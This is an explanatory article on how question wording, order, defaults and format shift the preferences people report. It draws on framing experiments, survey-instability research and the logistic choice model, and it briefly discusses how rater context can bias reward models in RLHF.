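# Reported and latent preferences: how the way people are asked changes what they say they want

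## What is the difference between a reported preference and a latent one?

A reported preference is what a person says, marks or votes for when asked what they want or which of two options is better. A latent preference is the ranking of the options that the person is assumed to hold regardless of how they are asked. Pollsters, economists, psychologists and companies that train AI systems on human ratings collect reports hoping to learn what people want. Behavioural scientists have known for about sixty years that a report can differ from the latent preference, sometimes by enough to change which option wins.

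In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) asked 132 undergraduates two questions, separated by a short filler problem. One was whether they would accept a gamble with a 10% chance of winning $95 and a 90% chance of losing $5. The other was whether they would pay $5 to enter a lottery with a 10% chance of winning $100 and a 90% chance of winning nothing. The two offers have the same outcomes, because after the $5 entry fee the lottery also leaves a winner $95 better off and a loser $5 worse off. But 55 students accepted one and refused the other. Of those, 42 refused the gamble and accepted the lottery, while 13 did the opposite, so acceptance was 22 percentage points higher for the lottery. Half the students saw the questions in reverse order, so order alone cannot explain the gap. Kahneman and Tversky attribute it to people minding $5 less when they think of it as a payment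 than when they think of it as a loss.

Only the wording changed between the two questions. Wording is part of the elicitation context, which is everything about how a question is asked that can vary without changing the options. The context also includes the order of the options, the response format, the questioner, the audience and the interface. Invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the options, or equivalent methods of asking, produce the same ranking. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe it as so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. An economist who writes v(A) for the value of option A assumes invariance, because the notation makes the value depend only on the option and not on how it is described.

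Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. Some well-known pairs may not pass that test. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket, and 46% said they would buy another. Another group imagined losing a $10 bill on the way in, and 88% said they would still pay for a ticket. Both groups are $10 poorer, but paying twice for the same seat may annoy people more than losing cash does. Kahneman and Tversky concede that if the annoyance counts as a real consequence, the answers do not violate invariance.

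The economists Goldin and Reck (2018) make a similar distinction in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. They call a feature of the setting a "frame" only if it does not affect which option the person prefers to end up with. Somebody who picks hot chocolate over ice cream in winter and the reverse in summer has not contradicted themselves, because the season changes which one they prefer.

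### Stated and revealed preferences

One response to unreliable answers is to watch what people do instead of asking them. A stated preference is one that a person expresses in answer to a question. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour, such as purchases. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, with some reason, because actions have consequences that answers often lack. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes a company where two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of that group planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

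But behaviour also depends on context. Beshears and colleagues also report on four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Someone who inferred preferences from enrolment would conclude that most employees did not want the plan before the change and that most did after it.

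For this reason Beshears and colleagues separate revealed preferences from what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. A normative preference is not quite the same as a latent one. An employee might firmly prefer to keep all her savings in her employer's shares, and report this accurately every time, but be wrong about the risk. Her latent preference would be stable but contrary to her interests.

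Choices that shift with the default can still put bounds on how many people want an option. In an invented example from Goldin and Reck, an internet company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give it when they have to opt in, while 65% give it when they have to opt out. If the default only ever draws people towards itself, 40 customers in 100 would share their data under either policy, 35 would refuse under either, and 25 go along with the default. If the consistent customers choose what they want, the share who want to give permission is between 40% and 65%. The choices alone can't narrow that range, because they don't show what the other 25 want.

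The problem is worse if the default attracts some people and repels others. Goldin and Reck show that a majority can then prefer one option even though most people choose the other under every observed frame. Suppose that 30 people in 100 always accept an offer and 40 always refuse it. The remaining 30 all want it, but 15 of them accept only under one default and 15 only under the other. Under either default 45 people accept, although 60 want the offer, so two ways of asking can give the same result and still misrepresent what most people want.

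### Why a report can miss

A report can fail to match a latent preference for several quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A reported preference sometimes differs from the latent one by accident. A respondent misreads a line, clicks the wrong box, or wavers between two options that they like about equally. Random errors like these have a fairly small effect on the overall results of a large group. If 45% of people prefer A to B and one person in ten answers by tossing a coin, the reported share for A is 45.5%, and B still wins. Beshears and colleagues point out that when errors average out to nearly zero, a group's behaviour still carries information about what its members typically want.

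The inconsistencies in the lottery answers look systematic rather than random. If the wording had made no difference and the students had merely wavered, the 55 inconsistent ones should have split about evenly. They split 42 to 13, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided less than once in five thousand tries. The context moved most of the people it affected in the same direction, which is systematic distortion. Tversky and Kahneman considered such departures from the rational model "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and averaging over more people does not remove them.

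Respondents may also know what they want but deliberately report something else. An employee who dislikes the new office layout may praise it when a manager asks. The latent preference is intact, and the employee might state it freely to a friend, so a clearer question would not help much, but a different audience might. Observing behaviour may not reveal the preference either, because people sometimes act, as well as speak, to make an impression.

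Finally, a person may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about people who rate AI answers, cites work by the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was quite low, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion to measure. An answer from someone with no opinion is called a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In intermediate cases, people construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

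### The logistic choice rule

A short formula shows how random error and context combine. The probability that a person reports preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = σ(v_A − v_B + γc), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here v_A and v_B are the latent values of the two options, c describes the elicitation context, and γ is how strongly that context affects the report. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the terms in the brackets sum to zero, the person is equally likely to report either option. A large positive sum makes a report of A nearly certain, and a large negative sum does the same for B. The model includes random error, so even someone who values B more will sometimes report A.

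Without the term γc, this is the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces its history to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. One argument for the logistic shape is that it lets odds multiply along a chain. If the odds of choosing A over B are 2 to 1, and the odds of choosing B over C are 3 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C are 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues note that the best-known alternative, based on the normal distribution, usually gives very similar results.

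The extra term also has a precedent in chess. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a 1977 extension in which a player's chance of winning depends on the difference in strength plus a bonus for playing white, the side that moves first. Applying the same form to survey answers is an analogy, with the wording or order of a question taking the place of the white pieces. It is also a simplification, since a single γ makes the context's effect the same whatever the options are.

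Suppose people value B slightly more than A, so v_A − v_B = −0.2, and some feature of the question favours A, with γc = +0.5.

| Context | Sum in the brackets | Share reporting A |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (γc = 0) | −0.2 | 45% |
| Favours A (γc = +0.5) | +0.3 | 57% |
| Favours B (γc = −0.5) | −0.7 | 33% |

B wins with 55% of the reports in a neutral context but loses with 43% in the context that favours A, although nobody's latent values have changed.

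A larger sample makes this worse, because it measures the reported 57% more precisely when the figure that matters is 45%. With 100 respondents, the reported share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so there is roughly a one-in-twenty chance that sampling luck will put B ahead. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error is half a point and that chance is almost zero.

The error can't be detected from that one survey, because a population that really values A more, with v_A − v_B = +0.3 and no pull from the context, would also produce 57%. An analyst who can also run the survey with the context reversed can recover the true difference. Converting 57% and 33% back into sums gives +0.3 and −0.7, and their average is the true difference, −0.2. This works in chess, where each player can take white in turn, but it is less clear what the reverse of the word "lottery" would be, or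 which wording of the bet is neutral.

The pull in this example is modest. At each of the four companies with the savings plans, enrolment rose from at most 43% to at least 86%. That is a shift of at least 2.1 on the formula's scale, about four times the pull here.

A formula can include v_A even if nobody has such a value in mind. Goldin and Reck define preferences by how far each option serves a person's objectives, "whatever those may be", which assumes that the objectives are definite enough to rank the options. That seems safe enough for a child choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but much less so for a respondent facing a question they have never thought about. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference for A, equivalent to a difference of 1.1 in the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that interpretation in many cases, but point out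 that models of this kind do not distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that merely follow surface wording or the order of presentation. Whether latent preferences exist, and for which questions, remains open at this stage.

### How comparisons train an AI system

The Bradley–Terry model, without a context term, is also a standard tool for training AI systems on human judgments. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two AI answers and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to fit a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. They then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In an influential early version, described in *Deep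 Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to score with a handwritten formula. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF is now one part of a longer training process for language models, alongside methods that reward answers that can be verified.

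Christiano and colleagues allowed for random error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but their equation has no term for context. If every comparison takes place in a context that adds 0.5 in favour of one kind of answer, a reward model fitted this way will include the 0.5 in its scores. In the worked example, it would score A 0.3 higher than B, and training would push the AI system towards the answer that people value less. Hiring more raters would not correct this, for the same reason that a larger survey does not.

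The scores need careful reading even without such a pull. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy for judgments, not an absolute measurement, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values are literally a single number. When raters disagree, the score also depends on who did the rating and how the developers combined their choices, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects the idea that pooling recovers a neutral "human preference". Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic problem that the procedure assumes the rater has a preference between the answers, when a rater who has to score a generic greeting may have none and will still enter a number.

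## How do people arrive at an answer when asked what they want?

Most people can say within seconds whether they favour a policy, even one they have never considered. Psychologists who study surveys usually divide this process into four stages. The respondent works out what the question means, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings from memory, combines them into a judgment, and fits the judgment to one of the answers on offer. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) applied this scheme to questions about attitudes, and *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) developed it into a broader theory of how people answer surveys.

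### What can go wrong at each stage

Respondents first have to decide what a question covers. If a pollster asks whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre, someone who pictures a rush-hour charge for commuters is judging a different policy from someone who pictures a charge at all hours that includes delivery vans. People also guess at terms they don't know. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of research on empty answers, describes a survey in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about the Monetary Control Act, a very obscure bill. Many of those who gave an opinion assumed from the name that the bill would curb inflation, but it was about bank regulation.

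At the retrieval stage, people recall only a fraction of what they know. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a teacher who told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

Other people recall many relevant considerations but cannot decide how much weight to give each. Zaller and Feldman cite a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work, and he never decided which mattered more.

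The last stage is to fit the judgment to the available answers. A respondent who would support the charge if nurses were exempt has to turn that into a yes or a no. Rating scales can be harder still. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same questions twice in one survey, with other questions in between. When asked to place themselves on a standard seven-point scale between tougher and looser environmental regulation, 53% gave a different answer the second time. Almost nobody changed their answer to a question about their gender. Some of that difference arises because seven options leave more room for small slips than a short list. Respondents may also adjust an answer at this stage to please the interviewer or to look good.

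Tourangeau and Rasinski point out that earlier questions can affect all four stages. After a question about air pollution, a respondent might see the charge as an environmental measure, remember a child's asthma and give it more weight than the cost of driving. The scheme is also idealised. Researchers have little direct evidence that people go through the stages in order, and someone who made up their mind years ago may just recall their decision.

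### Vague minds or vague questions

Much of the debate about what lies behind survey answers began in 1964, when Converse reported low correlations between the answers that the same Americans gave at different times. The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center had interviewed them in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to Smith, the correlations between answers two years apart were about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means that the first answer does not help predict the second.

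Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. The overall totals barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to almost exactly offset changes in the other. People's answers also typically correlated as strongly over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of mind should have weakened the correlation over the longer period.

A deliberately simple model could fit the answers people gave when asked the same question twice. In this model, some people have an opinion that never changes, and everyone else picks an answer at random. If the guessers are equally likely to choose either of two sides, half of them will repeat their first answer by chance. So if 20% of respondents switch sides, 40% must be guessing.

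The third interview provides a test of this model. Under this model, anyone who switched between 1956 and 1958 was guessing, so their 1958 answers should be unrelated to their 1960 answers. Those who did not switch should be a mixture of guessers and people with firm opinions, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be moderately correlated. The prediction was almost exactly right for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and roughly right for the others. On the most extreme reading of such data, up to 80% of people had no real position on some issues.

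Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same panel and attributed the unstable answers to the questions. In his model, each answer is a stable opinion plus an error caused by vague wording and response categories. If opinions stay fixed and the errors are independent, the correlation between two interviews equals the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that 40% of the variation is opinion and 60% is error. Because people make new errors at each interview, the correlation is the same after two years as after four, so Achen's model explains the flat correlations as well as Converse's does.

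Once Achen allowed for this error, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found only slight differences across the population in how well people understood the questions. This counts against Converse's account, which implies that people who pay little attention to politics should guess much more often. Achen also noted that Converse had to revise his questions before putting them to congressmen, because the simple wording made them so difficult to answer.

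Zaller and Feldman object to his reply because calling error "measurement error" does little to explain it when it makes up half or more of the variation. They also cite later studies by each of them that used tests of political knowledge and did find less random variation in the answers of better-informed people.

### Sampling from conflicting considerations

Zaller and Feldman think that most people have more thoughts about issues than Converse allowed, but less settled opinions than Achen assumed. Their model uses "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It assumes that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, and that they answer by averaging across whichever ones come to mind at that moment. It also assumes that which ones come to mind is partly a matter of chance, although people are more likely to recall those they have thought about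 recently.

Suppose a resident holds six considerations in favour of the charge on drivers and four against. When the pollster asks, three of the ten come to mind at random, and the resident sides with the majority of those three. There are 120 possible sets of three. In 20 of them, all three considerations favour the charge, and in another 60, exactly two do. The resident therefore supports the charge with probability 80/120, or 0.67. If the pollster asks again much later and a new random set of three comes to mind, the two answers will differ with probability 0.44 (2 × 0.67 × 0.33).

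Suppose an earlier question about the cost of living ensures that one opposing consideration, the expense for low-paid drivers, is among the three. The resident will then support the charge only if the other two are both favourable. This is true of 15 of the 36 pairs that could be drawn from the remaining nine considerations, so the probability of support falls to 0.42. If everyone in the city had the same ten considerations, a poll would show 67% support without the earlier question and 42% with it, even though people's beliefs would be the same in both cases. In the logistic choice rule, the earlier question would count as a context effect of about −1.0.

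People who think of more considerations should give more consistent answers and be harder to sway. If the resident thinks of five considerations instead of three, the probability of supporting the charge is 0.74 without the earlier question and 0.60 with it. If the resident thinks of all ten, they always support the charge.

Zaller and Feldman tested the model on survey interviews with 457 Americans in May 1987 and 360 in June. Respondents answered questions on job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. Half described what came to mind just before answering, and half just after. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), a first report on these data, found that about 40% of those who described their thoughts before answering gave reasons on both sides of an issue within a single interview. About two-thirds did so across the two interviews.

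The mix of reasons also predicted who would switch. Among people who explained themselves after answering, those whose remarks all pointed one way kept the same answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those with evenly balanced remarks did so 50% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, though there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue. Because explanations given afterwards may partly be justifications of the answer, the people who gave their reasons first are a better test. Among them the gap was smaller, with one-sided people keeping their answer 73% to 88% of the time and evenly balanced people 54% to 63%.

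The model predicts that prompting people to think before answering will make their answers more stable, because they will draw on more considerations. But the prompting did not make answers more stable from May to June, and less-informed people even seemed to become less consistent. A flaw in the design makes this hard to interpret, because only the people who explained themselves afterwards could say they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less informed did. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable. Wilson's explanation is that people asked for reasons think too much about arguments and too little about their feelings. In terms of the model, they draw a skewed sample of considerations instead of a larger one.

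The model may also make people seem too easily influenced. Zaller later acknowledged that his 1992 book, which developed these ideas further, had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Some answers cannot come from a prior opinion on the matter. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the area whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed." There was no such act, but Smith reports that 33% took a side. According to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion*, those who did were about evenly split.

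Random answers would produce an even split, but so could people who guessed at the act's purpose and disagreed about whether they would like it. Later versions of the question support the second explanation. When the *Washington Post* told people in 1995 that President Clinton wanted the act repealed, 43% gave an opinion, and Democrats sided with him while Republicans did not. The Huffington Post's *Americans Want To Repeal What?* reports a repeat with the polling company YouGov that named President Obama instead, in which Republicans were more than ten times as likely as Democrats to disagree with him. These respondents had no view on the act, so they used their views on the president to work out an answer.

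The share of people who will give an opinion on a policy that does not exist varies. When YouGov asked the question in Britain without naming a politician, 18% gave an opinion, 9% for repeal and 9% against (Jones, *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*). Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, also found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate such policies.

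Most people did not give an opinion on the made-up issues, so these studies don't show that answers about real issues are mostly invented. But an opinion about a real issue can rest on very little information. In a Gallup poll that Smith cites, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether it was balanced at the time, and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. Still, not knowing a fact is weak evidence that a person has no preference, because someone who dislikes government borrowing on principle doesn't need the exact figure.

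### Offering "don't know"

An obvious remedy is to tell respondents that they may say they don't know. In experiments by Schuman and Presser, this typically raised the share who gave that answer by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 4.7% of respondents did not place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative when the interviewer didn't mention the option of saying "don't know", compared with 22.4% when the interviewer did.

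In the 1987 survey, offering a "no interest" option had a larger effect on less-informed people. It raised the share of them who gave no opinion from 4% to 38%, compared with a rise from 3% to 16% among the best informed.

Some people who choose a "don't know" option do have preferences. In the 1956 election survey, respondents could say either that they had no opinion or that they were unsure and it depended. Of those who did not take a side, about 60% had no opinion and 34% were unsure. In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers judged that 45% of the "don't knows" came from people torn between the alternatives. Others may say they don't know because they are shy or want to hide an unpopular opinion. Offering the option therefore removes some empty answers, along with those of people who have mixed views, such as a resident with six considerations on one side and four on the other.

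### Settling for a good-enough answer

Even people who could work out a careful answer may not bother. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. In the weaker form, respondents go through all four stages carelessly, perhaps stopping at the first consideration that comes to mind. In the stronger form, they skip retrieval and judgment and look for an answer that will seem reasonable. They might choose the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, give every item on a list the same rating, or say "don't know" to move on sooner.

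Krosnick argues that satisficing becomes more likely as a question gets harder, and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase. Long sentences, unfamiliar words and many response options make a question harder. Ability includes practice in thinking about the subject as well as general skill with words and ideas. Motivation falls when people don't care about the topic, think their answers won't matter, or have already answered many questions.

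To measure the effect of haste, Jenke and King asked people to choose between two candidates described by short lists of characteristics, then later asked them to make the same choice again. When respondents had only two seconds to answer, about half changed their choice, as would be expected if they had tossed a coin. With six seconds, 26% did. Among respondents who said they had nothing on their minds before the survey, 21% changed their choice, and the figure was 13 percentage points higher among those who were very preoccupied.

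However, answering carefully does not remove the problem. Among people who could take as long as they liked, the share who switched stopped falling at 22%, after about ten seconds. Satisficing can also produce stable answers, since someone who always picks the first option will give the same answer until the researcher changes the order.

### Which observations tell the accounts apart

Asking people the same question twice shows that their answers vary, but it doesn't show why. Other tests separate the accounts better.

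| What lies behind the answer | Asking one person many times | Making the question clearer | Bringing an opposing consideration to mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the person guesses | Even split | No change | No change |
| A firm opinion and a vague question | Mostly the same side | Steadier answers | Little change |
| Conflicting considerations | Leans to one side | Little change | Support falls, mostly among the ambivalent |

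Zaller and Feldman report that when researchers interviewed the same people three to five times, each person's answers fluctuated a great deal, but around a stable level. This is evidence against pure guessing and fits either of the other accounts.

The evidence is mixed on whether clearer questions produce more stable answers. Jenke and King rewrote four questions from a long-running American election survey to remove known faults, such as asking two things at once. None of the rewrites made a statistically significant difference to how often people changed their answers. But when they compared eleven questions of varying difficulty, instability rose steeply with the time people needed to answer. Achen may therefore have been right that difficult questions produce unstable answers, even if the usual improvements to wording don't make them much easier.

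The third test supports the explanation that people hold conflicting considerations. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 study by Tourangeau and others in which earlier questions caused an average shift of 19 percentage points in the answers of people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important. Other respondents' answers did not change. Someone who answers at random has no reason to respond to the content of an earlier question, although someone who makes up an opinion on the spot might respond strongly.

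Jenke and King doubt that considerations explain much of the instability. They reasoned that if shifting considerations caused it, people given the same prompt before both askings should answer more consistently. In their experiments, people did not. But the sampling model does not always predict greater consistency. If the resident in the worked example hears the same opposing consideration before both askings, the chance of support is 0.42 each time. The chance of two different answers then rises slightly, from 44% to 49%, because the prompt moves the resident closer to an even split.

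Jenke and King argue that human choice is partly random even when people know which option is better. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. To test whether this was because people were uncertain about their own preferences, Jenke and King told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices. Always choosing A gives the best odds, but 45% didn't, and the average across eight experiments of this kind was about half. This is good evidence that many people don't simply pick the likelier option, but weaker evidence of randomness, since some of them may have split their votes on purpose to hedge.

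Jenke and King accept that their explanation is compatible with considerations that vary from moment to moment, and that a lasting preference can produce the same pattern of choices as a new judgment made each time.

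## How much do wording, order and method of asking change the answer?

Random wavering in people's answers largely cancels out in a large enough poll, but shifts caused by the way a question is asked may not. Survey researchers measure these shifts with split-sample experiments, in which they randomly divide respondents into groups and give each group a different version of the same question. The groups should hold the same views on average, so any difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the way of asking.

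### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg published one of the first experiments on question wording in 1941. One group of Americans was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another was asked whether it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) report in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* that 62% said no to allowing the speeches, while 46% said yes to forbidding them. Excluding people with no opinion, the figures are 75% and 54%. A newspaper could have reported a large majority against such speeches or a fairly even split, depending on which question it used.

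When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1974, 44% would not allow the speeches and 28% would forbid them. Americans had become much more tolerant by either measure, but the gap between the two wordings had shrunk only from 21 percentage points to 16.

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Hippler and Schwarz, in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986), attributed the gap to indifferent people, who want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them and so say no to both questions. If nobody in Rugg's survey would have said yes to both, 25% wanted to allow the speeches, 54% wanted to forbid them, and 21% were in between. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported Hippler and Schwarz's explanation.

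Holleman concluded in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) that people bring similar attitudes to both questions, and that the gap arises at the last stage of answering, when they translate those attitudes differently into "yes" and "no". If she is right, neither question is the wrong one to ask, but a "no" to one does not mean the same as a "yes" to the other.

The size of the effect of wording is hard to predict for a new question. In *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013) describe a meta-analysis of experiments that compared "forbid" with "allow". The average effect was large, but it varied so much that some experiments would show the opposite. They then tested thirteen other pairs of opposites in twelve Dutch experiments, in which people read a text and then rated its quality. Only five pairs had an effect that held across the studies.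 Readers rated a text as more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was, by about 0.6 points on a roughly seven-point scale. Choosing between "clear" and "unclear" in the question made no general difference.

Adding a single word can also change answers, though usually by less. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether someone who opposed all religion should be "allowed to speak" in their town, and 65.8% said yes. When the phrase was "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. On the scale of the logistic choice rule, this difference is a pull of about 0.3, compared with 0.9 for Rugg's two wordings. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. The extra word raised support in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but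 not in the other six. They argue that it works only where freedom is an especially prominent value, which they judged from survey data and the words of national anthems. Their explanation is plausible, but eleven countries are too few to establish it firmly.

### The order of the questions

In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send news home. In another group, which was first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said that the United States should admit Communist ones. The usual explanation is that people feel they should be even-handed, so they find it awkward to deny the other side a right they have just claimed for their own. Asking about Communist reporters first lowered support for American reporters abroad, but only among people who had just opposed admitting Communists, as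 this explanation predicts.

Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, along with twelve others, in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. They replaced the Communist countries with North Korea or another suitable country. The order effect was 0.30 standard deviations, or at most about 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, compared with 36 points in 1948.

The effect was statistically significant in 36% of the samples. Many of the samples had only about 100 people, and an effect of 0.30 would reach significance in a sample that small only about a third of the time. The results are therefore what one would expect if the effect were modest and about the same everywhere.

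Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, tested the even-handedness explanation more directly. They reasoned that a norm of even-handedness can change answers only where people already favour one side. They asked one question about whether labour unions should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns and another about whether businesses should. In the original American study from 1947, support for business spending was 13% when that question came first and 24% when it followed the one about unions.

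The effect reappeared in the United States in 2014 but was only 5 points. Canadians, Britons and the Dutch also favoured unions and became more willing to let businesses spend after answering about unions. Danes and Taiwanese favoured businesses and became more willing to let unions spend after answering about businesses. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people did not clearly favour either, the order made no difference. The results in Iceland only partly fitted the prediction.

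A second experiment found larger effects that are harder to explain. In 1979, 61% of Americans said, when asked this first, that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. Only 48% said so when they had just been asked about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. Stark and colleagues found a similar drop in 13 of 14 samples from 12 countries. It was about 21 points in both German samples, 10.7 in Norway and 3.4 in Sweden. Only the Japanese sample showed no effect.

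The cause of this well-established effect is uncertain. One explanation is contrast, where wanting no more children may seem a weaker reason for abortion after a very strong reason than it would on its own. But in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, support still dropped even though people supported abortion about equally in both cases when each question came first, so there should have been no contrast.

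### The disease problem

The best-known wording experiment is about an imaginary epidemic that would kill 600 people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 152 students a choice between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B would have a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose A.

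Another 155 students read about the same epidemic but saw the results described as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Under programme D there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. C has the same outcome as A, and D the same as B. But only 22% chose C, while 78% chose D.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky options. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that feeling grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people then counts as 14.1. Saving 600 counts as 24.5, and a one-in-three chance of doing so counts as 8.2, so the certain programme seems better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, losing 400 people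 counts as −20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 counts as −16.3, so the gamble seems better.

The original shift of 50 percentage points is a pull of 2.2 on the logistic scale, about as large as the effect of changing the default in the savings plans. Later estimates are smaller. In the 36 samples of Klein and colleagues, the effect was 0.60 standard deviations, or a gap of at most about 29 points, compared with 1.13 standard deviations in the original. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and never in the wrong direction. It showed no sign of differing between American and foreign samples, or between the laboratory and the internet. The effect is real, but the original figures of 72% and 22% overstate its typical size.

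### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

These experiments count as violations of invariance only if the two versions describe the same options. Several critics think that they often don't.

In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will. On that reading, on average A is better than B and C is worse than D, so choosing A and D is consistent. In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel reported that most people read the numbers as minimums, and that the effect vanished when he wrote "exactly 200" and "exactly 400". But Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin found in 2016 that the effect survived when they removed the ambiguity. The ambiguity may explain part of the effect, but researchers dispute how much.

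A speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can give listeners information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that people tend to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and that listeners know this. By the same reasoning, an official who describes a programme by the lives it saves may seem to be recommending it. A respondent who notices this has learned something about the official, though not necessarily about the programme.

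The order of questions can also change how people interpret them. Someone who has just been asked about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect may assume that the next question, about a woman who wants no more children, excludes that case, because people rarely ask the same thing twice in conversation. The lower support would then be a sensible answer to a narrower question. However, when George Bishop and colleagues asked people to explain their views on the second question, none mentioned birth defects.

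The objection is strongest for "forbid" and "allow", where there is an obvious position between the two. It is much weaker for another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which 150 people made two choices on the same page:

| Choice | Option | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First | A sure gain of $240 | 84% |
| First | A 25% chance to gain $1,000 | 16% |
| Second | A sure loss of $750 | 13% |
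| Second | A 75% chance to lose $1,000 | 87% |

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. Only 3% chose the combination that gives a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the amounts and offered these two combinations directly, all 86 people in a new group took the better one. Both versions gave the amounts and probabilities explicitly, and a modified version with real money produced similar results. It seems unlikely that any hint about the options made the worse combination attractive.

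### When choices and prices disagree

Most of these doubts about meaning don't apply to preference reversals, because people see the same options in the same words and only the task changes. A typical experiment uses two bets with nearly the same expected value, the average amount each would pay per play if played many times.

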